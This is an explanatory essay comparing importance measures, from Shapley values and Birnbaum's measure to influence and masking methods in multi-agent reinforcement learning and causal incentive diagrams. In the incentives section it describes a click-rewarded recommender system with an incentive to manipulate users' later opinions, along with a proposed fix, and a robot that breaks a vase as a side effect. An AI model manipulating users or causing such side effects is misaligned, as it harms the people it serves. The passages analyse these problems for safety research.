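The Shapley value and Birnbaum's measure are closely related. As Marichal and Mathonet (2012) explain in *Computing system signatures through reliability functions*, one can get the Shapley value by giving all the parts the same reliability p and averaging Birnbaum's measure over every p from 0 to 1:

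$$\int_0^1\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]dp=\tfrac23,\qquad \int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp=\tfrac16$$

If the parts' lifetimes are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, a part's Shapley value is also the probability that its failure is the one that stops the factory. Calculating the value directly for n parts requires the output of all 2ⁿ combinations, but the integral requires only a formula for the system's reliability.

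All five measures rank C first, partly because the parts are equally reliable. The last row gives the gain from replacing a part with one that never fails. According to Wolfram's *ImprovementImportance*, a page of software documentation, this equals Birnbaum's measure times the probability that the part has failed. If the controller is 99.9% reliable and each generator only 70%, Birnbaum's measure is 0.91 for C and 0.30 for each generator, while the improvement measure is 0.0009 for C and 0.09 for each generator. Upgrading C would then help the system least, even though its failure would do the most harm.

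It is also not always best to start with the weakest part. Szajowski and Średnicka calculate Birnbaum's measure for three parts with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. The least reliable part scores highest (0.9504) if the system needs all three, but the most reliable part scores highest (0.002) if any one is enough. The ranking can also depend on whether one measures the effect of changing a part or its statistical association with the system. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) uses the covariance between a part's state and the system's. For a system that needs any two of three parts, with reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the covariance reverses Birnbaum's order. The state of a part that is nearly always broken hardly varies, so its covariance with the system's state is small, even if repairing the part would help a great deal.

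Shapley values also depend on how the system is divided into parts. If an accountant counts the two generators as a single power unit, the unit and the controller each have a Shapley value of ½, whereas the generators' separate values add up to only ⅓. Birnbaum's measure handles grouping better, because a generator's importance for the factory is its importance for the power unit multiplied by the unit's importance for the factory. For generator A, this is 0.1 × 0.9, the 0.09 in the table. An engineer can therefore analyse each unit separately and then combine the results.

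### The operator's policy

So far, the factory has switched to the other generator by itself. Now suppose an operator chooses which generator to connect and always connects A. All the parts work until one is lost.

| Part lost | Cost under the old policy | Cost once the operator re-optimises |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

A is as important as C under the old policy, but no more important than B once the operator re-optimises. The middle column shows what to expect just after a failure, and the last column shows what the factory can still achieve.

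Real operators fall somewhere between these extremes, so the importance of A depends on how quickly they adapt. If the factory produces 1 unit at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, its total discounted output is 10. Losing A reduces that total by 10 if the operator never reacts, and by nothing if the operator switches to B at once. If the operator takes three steps to notice and switch, the loss is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

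If the old policy was optimal while the part was there, the loss under that policy is at least as large as the loss after re-optimising. If it was not optimal, the loss under it can be smaller. Suppose generator A produces 0.6 units per step and generator B produces 1, but the operator uses A out of habit. Losing B does not change output under the old policy, but it lowers the best possible output by 0.4 per step. If the operator ranked the generators by loss under the old policy, B would rank below A and seem like the one to sell, even though it is the better generator.

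### Influence between learning agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the parts of the system are themselves agents, and usually nobody has a formula for how they affect one another. Pieroth and colleagues estimate this from their behaviour. In a state s where all the agents together take actions a, the *impact sample* is the most that agent i could change agent j's value by choosing a different action while the others keep theirs:

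$$U^{i\to j}(s,a)=\max_{a_i}Q^j_\pi(s,a_{-i},a_i)-\min_{a_i}Q^j_\pi(s,a_{-i},a_i)$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The *total impact measurement* averages this over states and actions, each weighted by how often it occurs in the long run:

$$TI^{i\to j}(\pi)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,U^{i\to j}(s,a)$$

The *state impact measurement* takes the average over actions in a single state. Suppose an agent controls an emergency brake that can change another agent's value by 50, but only in a state that occurs once in a thousand steps. The first agent's state impact is 50 in that state, but its total impact is 0.05.

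In the factory, let each part be an agent that works with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise idles, with no effect on later steps. C's choice changes the output by 1 whenever at least one generator works, so its total impact on anyone who receives the output is 0.99. A's total impact is 0.09. In this simple case, total impact equals Birnbaum's measure.

Total impact can miss influence that takes several unusual actions in a row, because Q is calculated as if everyone returns to the current policy after one step. Suppose an agent could open a safe by taking two actions in a row, but almost never takes either under its current policy. The first action has almost no measured impact because the second rarely follows it, and the second adds little to the total because the state where it matters almost never occurs. An attainable-utility measure would register the ability to open the safe,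 because the optimal policy for a reward that depends on what is inside includes both actions.

As each agent learns the Q-function in the ordinary way, it also calculates an impact sample at every step and moves a running average towards that sample. It has to observe the other agents' actions but doesn't have to experiment with them. If no learned Q-value is wrong by more than e, the measure is wrong by at most 2e, which is also the bound for any single difference in the AUP penalty. Pieroth and colleagues prove that the running average converges if the Q-learning does. Its limit is the impact calculated from the learned Q-values, so any error left in them remains in the result.

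They tested this in random worlds with five agents, five states and two actions per agent, where they could calculate the true impacts. The estimates improved steadily over 50 runs. The final error was largest when few agents depended on one another, because the true impact between independent agents is zero and any error in Q makes the maximum exceed the minimum. The method therefore tends to find influence where there is none, and an estimate below 2e may be entirely due to error.

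In a second experiment, three agents collected coins on a 10-by-10 grid. When agent 1 took a coin belonging to agent 2 or 3, the owner lost 2 points. Agent 3 also lost 2 points when agent 2 took one of its coins. Taking another agent's coin carried no other penalty. The agents learned to grab every coin they could. The method estimated that agent 1 had a large impact on all three agents, agent 2 on itself and agent 3, and agent 3 mainly on itself. These estimates match the penalties, which the method was not given. They are weaker evidence than the random worlds provide, because the true impacts are unknown and even agents that impose no penalty can block others or take coins first.

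The results form a matrix with a row for each influencing agent and a column for each affected agent. Dividing each entry in agent 3's column by the column's total ranks the agents by their importance to agent 3. If the entries are 4, 2 and 2, agent 1 has half of the influence on agent 3. Dividing each entry in agent 1's row by the row's total shows which agents it affects most and should therefore pay attention to. Rows need more care because their entries are in the units of different agents' rewards. Both kinds of shares leave out the overall size of the effects, so an agent with a tiny effect on everyone can have the same shares as one with a huge effect.

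*Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) measures an agent's influence on the state rather than on anyone's value. It calculates how much information the agent's action carries about the change in each feature of the state, given the other agents' actions, and counts a feature as influenced if that amount exceeds a threshold. A robot's walking, for example, has little effect on other robots' positions. This method identifies which features an agent influences, but a reward is still needed to determine which of those effects matter.

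### Idling one agent at a time

For a team that shares one reward, a simpler method is to see how much reward the team would lose if one member did nothing. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, call the average loss Agent Importance:

$$\text{importance of } i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t-r_t^{-i}\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the team's reward at step t, and $r_t^{-i}$ is what it would have been if agent i had taken the no-op. At each step, the program makes a copy of the environment for every agent and runs it with that agent idle. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of agents, whereas for exact Shapley values it grows exponentially. With 20 agents, computing the Shapley values for a single step took about two hours.

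In the factory with 90% reliability, Agent Importance is 0.891 for C and 0.081 for each generator. Agent Importance measures the gain from having the actual part instead of a failed one. Birnbaum's measure also includes the further gain from making the part perfect. For C, a perfect controller would add 0.099 to the 0.891, which gives Birnbaum's 0.99.

Mahjoub and colleagues tested Agent Importance in a simulated warehouse and in a foraging game where agents can collect food only if the combined level of the agents next to it is high enough. The measure had correlations of about 0.98 or more with both the Shapley values and the agents' individual rewards, which the agents never saw. The Shapley values reproduced the ranking by individual reward somewhat more consistently than Agent Importance did. When the researchers fixed the levels of three foragers at 1, 2 and 3, Agent Importance ranked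 them by level.

The measure also helped explain an odd result in the foraging game, where a simple learning algorithm had beaten a more sophisticated one. The simpler algorithm produced agents of more equal importance. Mahjoub and colleagues suggest that equal importance helps because the game assigns levels at random in each episode, so every agent has to be able to contribute. This is plausible, but equal importance could instead be a result of good performance.

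These correlations may not hold for teams with interchangeable members. If all three parts of the factory always work, Agent Importance is 1 for C and 0 for each generator, as with single removals. The formula also compares rewards only within the same step. A warehouse robot gets a reward on delivery, so idling it halfway there doesn't change the reward at that step, and the journey doesn't add to its measured importance. A similar problem arises in a simulated battle where the best known strategy requires some soldiers to die early. They contribute no reward afterwards, so their average importance is low, even though the strategy depends on them.

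Replacing an agent's action with a no-op may not remove all of its influence, because an idle robot can still block a corridor. Some simulators also lack a no-op. Mahjoub and colleagues describe earlier work by Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez that tried three substitutes for removing an agent: the no-op, a random action, and the action of a randomly chosen teammate. The no-op came closest to the true Shapley value.

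### Randomising as many agents as possible

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, use random actions instead. Their method, EMAI, needs to see only what each agent observes and does. It trains a second team of "masking agents", one for each original agent, which decide at every step whether to replace that agent's action with a random one. Their aim is to keep the team's expected reward as close as possible to its original level J(π), which the researchers estimate from 500 games:

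$$\min_\theta\left|J(\pi)-J(\pi^\theta)\right|$$

Here π^θ is the masking agents' policy, and J(π^θ) is the expected reward with their random actions mixed in. The masking agents also receive a bonus β for each action they randomise, since otherwise they could succeed by never randomising any. An agent is important at a given step if its masking agent is unlikely to randomise its action.

Training the masking agents together lets them account for redundancy. Suppose that all the parts in the factory normally work, and that a part acting at random works half the time. Randomising one generator doesn't reduce the expected reward, but randomising both reduces it by 0.25, because both then fail a quarter of the time. If the bonus is less than 0.25, the best plan is to randomise only one generator. But the objective has the same value whether that generator is A or B, so two identical generators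 can receive opposite scores. EMAI is better at finding a set of agents that the team can do without than at sharing credit fairly.

Chen and colleagues compared EMAI with three other methods on seven tasks involving simulated battles, football and navigation. At each step, they randomised the action of whichever agent a method ranked highest and measured how much the team's reward changed. EMAI did between 11% and 118% better than the others on this test, but the test favours EMAI because EMAI's training uses the same kind of disturbance.

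Two other tests are more informative. In one, the researchers added noise to what the top-ranked agent observed. In a battle between 27 marines and 30 enemies, this lowered the team's reward by 1.41 when EMAI chose the agent and by at most 0.48 when another method did. In the other, they replaced the top-ranked agent's action with one that had worked well in a similar situation. This raised the reward in a football task by 1.44 with EMAI and by 0.07 with the next best method. So the ranking finds agents worth protecting or correcting, and an attacker could use it to choose a target.

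The scores also change from moment to moment. In the football task, the most important player was first the one carrying the ball, then the one running to receive the pass, and finally the one with a chance to shoot. Of 36 people who watched replays with the top-ranked agents marked, 75% thought EMAI's choices matched their intuition better than those of the other methods.

### Knowing about a part and changing it

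Armstrong's definition allows the most important part to be either the one most valuable to know about or the one most valuable to change, and these can be different parts. Suppose the factory's operator can connect only one generator, doesn't know which parts are working, and can't switch later. If each part is 90% reliable, the chance of getting any output is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| Part | Gain from knowing whether it works | Gain from guaranteeing that it works |
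|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.09 |
| A | 0.081 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.081 | 0.09 |

Checking A lets the operator connect B if A has failed, which raises the chance of output to 0.891. Checking C doesn't help, because the operator would make the same choice whatever the result. Guaranteeing any one of the parts raises the chance to 0.9.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call these gains the value of information and the value of control. Both compare attainable utilities: the best the agent could do with the extra knowledge or control, and the best it could do without. The paper shows how to tell from a causal diagram which variables could have such a value. In the diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and there is a node for the agent's decision and another for its utility. One first deletes the arrows from observations that can't help the agent choose. The rules are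 then as follows:

| Property of a variable | When the diagram allows it |
|---|---|
| Value of information: the agent could do better by observing it | It could still tell the agent something about the utility its decision affects, given the decision and everything else it observes |
| Response incentive: every optimal policy responds to changes in it | A path of arrows leads from it to the decision |
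| Value of control: the agent could do better by setting it | A path of arrows leads from it to the utility |
| Instrumental control incentive: the agent can gain utility by influencing it | A path of arrows leads from the decision through it to the utility |

One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The user's original opinions have value of control because they affect the clicks, but the system can't change them. The posts do affect the user's later opinions, which also affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those later opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the original opinions, so that the later opinions no longer affect the reward.

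In another example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Among these hypothetical applicants, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, while gender affects neither. An optimal predictor therefore ignores gender but may respond to race, which it never observes. Withholding the name of the school removes the incentive to respond to race.

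If a diagram doesn't allow one of these properties, no system with that diagram has it. If the diagram allows it, some system with that diagram has it, but the one at hand may not. In the factory, an arrow runs from the controller to the output, so the diagram allows C to have value of information, but the table shows that this value is zero. It would be positive if the operator could also buy electricity that didn't have to pass through the controller, since knowing whether C had failed would then be useful. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the diagrams don't show which of two incentives is stronger, and that using them requires knowing the causal relationships first. Their results cover only a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy.

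An agent can damage something it has no incentive to control. In a comment on the forum post *Counterfactual control incentives*, the researchers behind the concept agreed that an agent may still influence such a variable as a side effect of pursuing its goal. The robot that breaks a vase on its way to the door, for example, has no incentive to control the vase. A diagram drawn for the robot's own reward can therefore show which parts the robot might have an incentive to control, but finding the parts it might damage requires a diagram or measure based on somebody else's reward.
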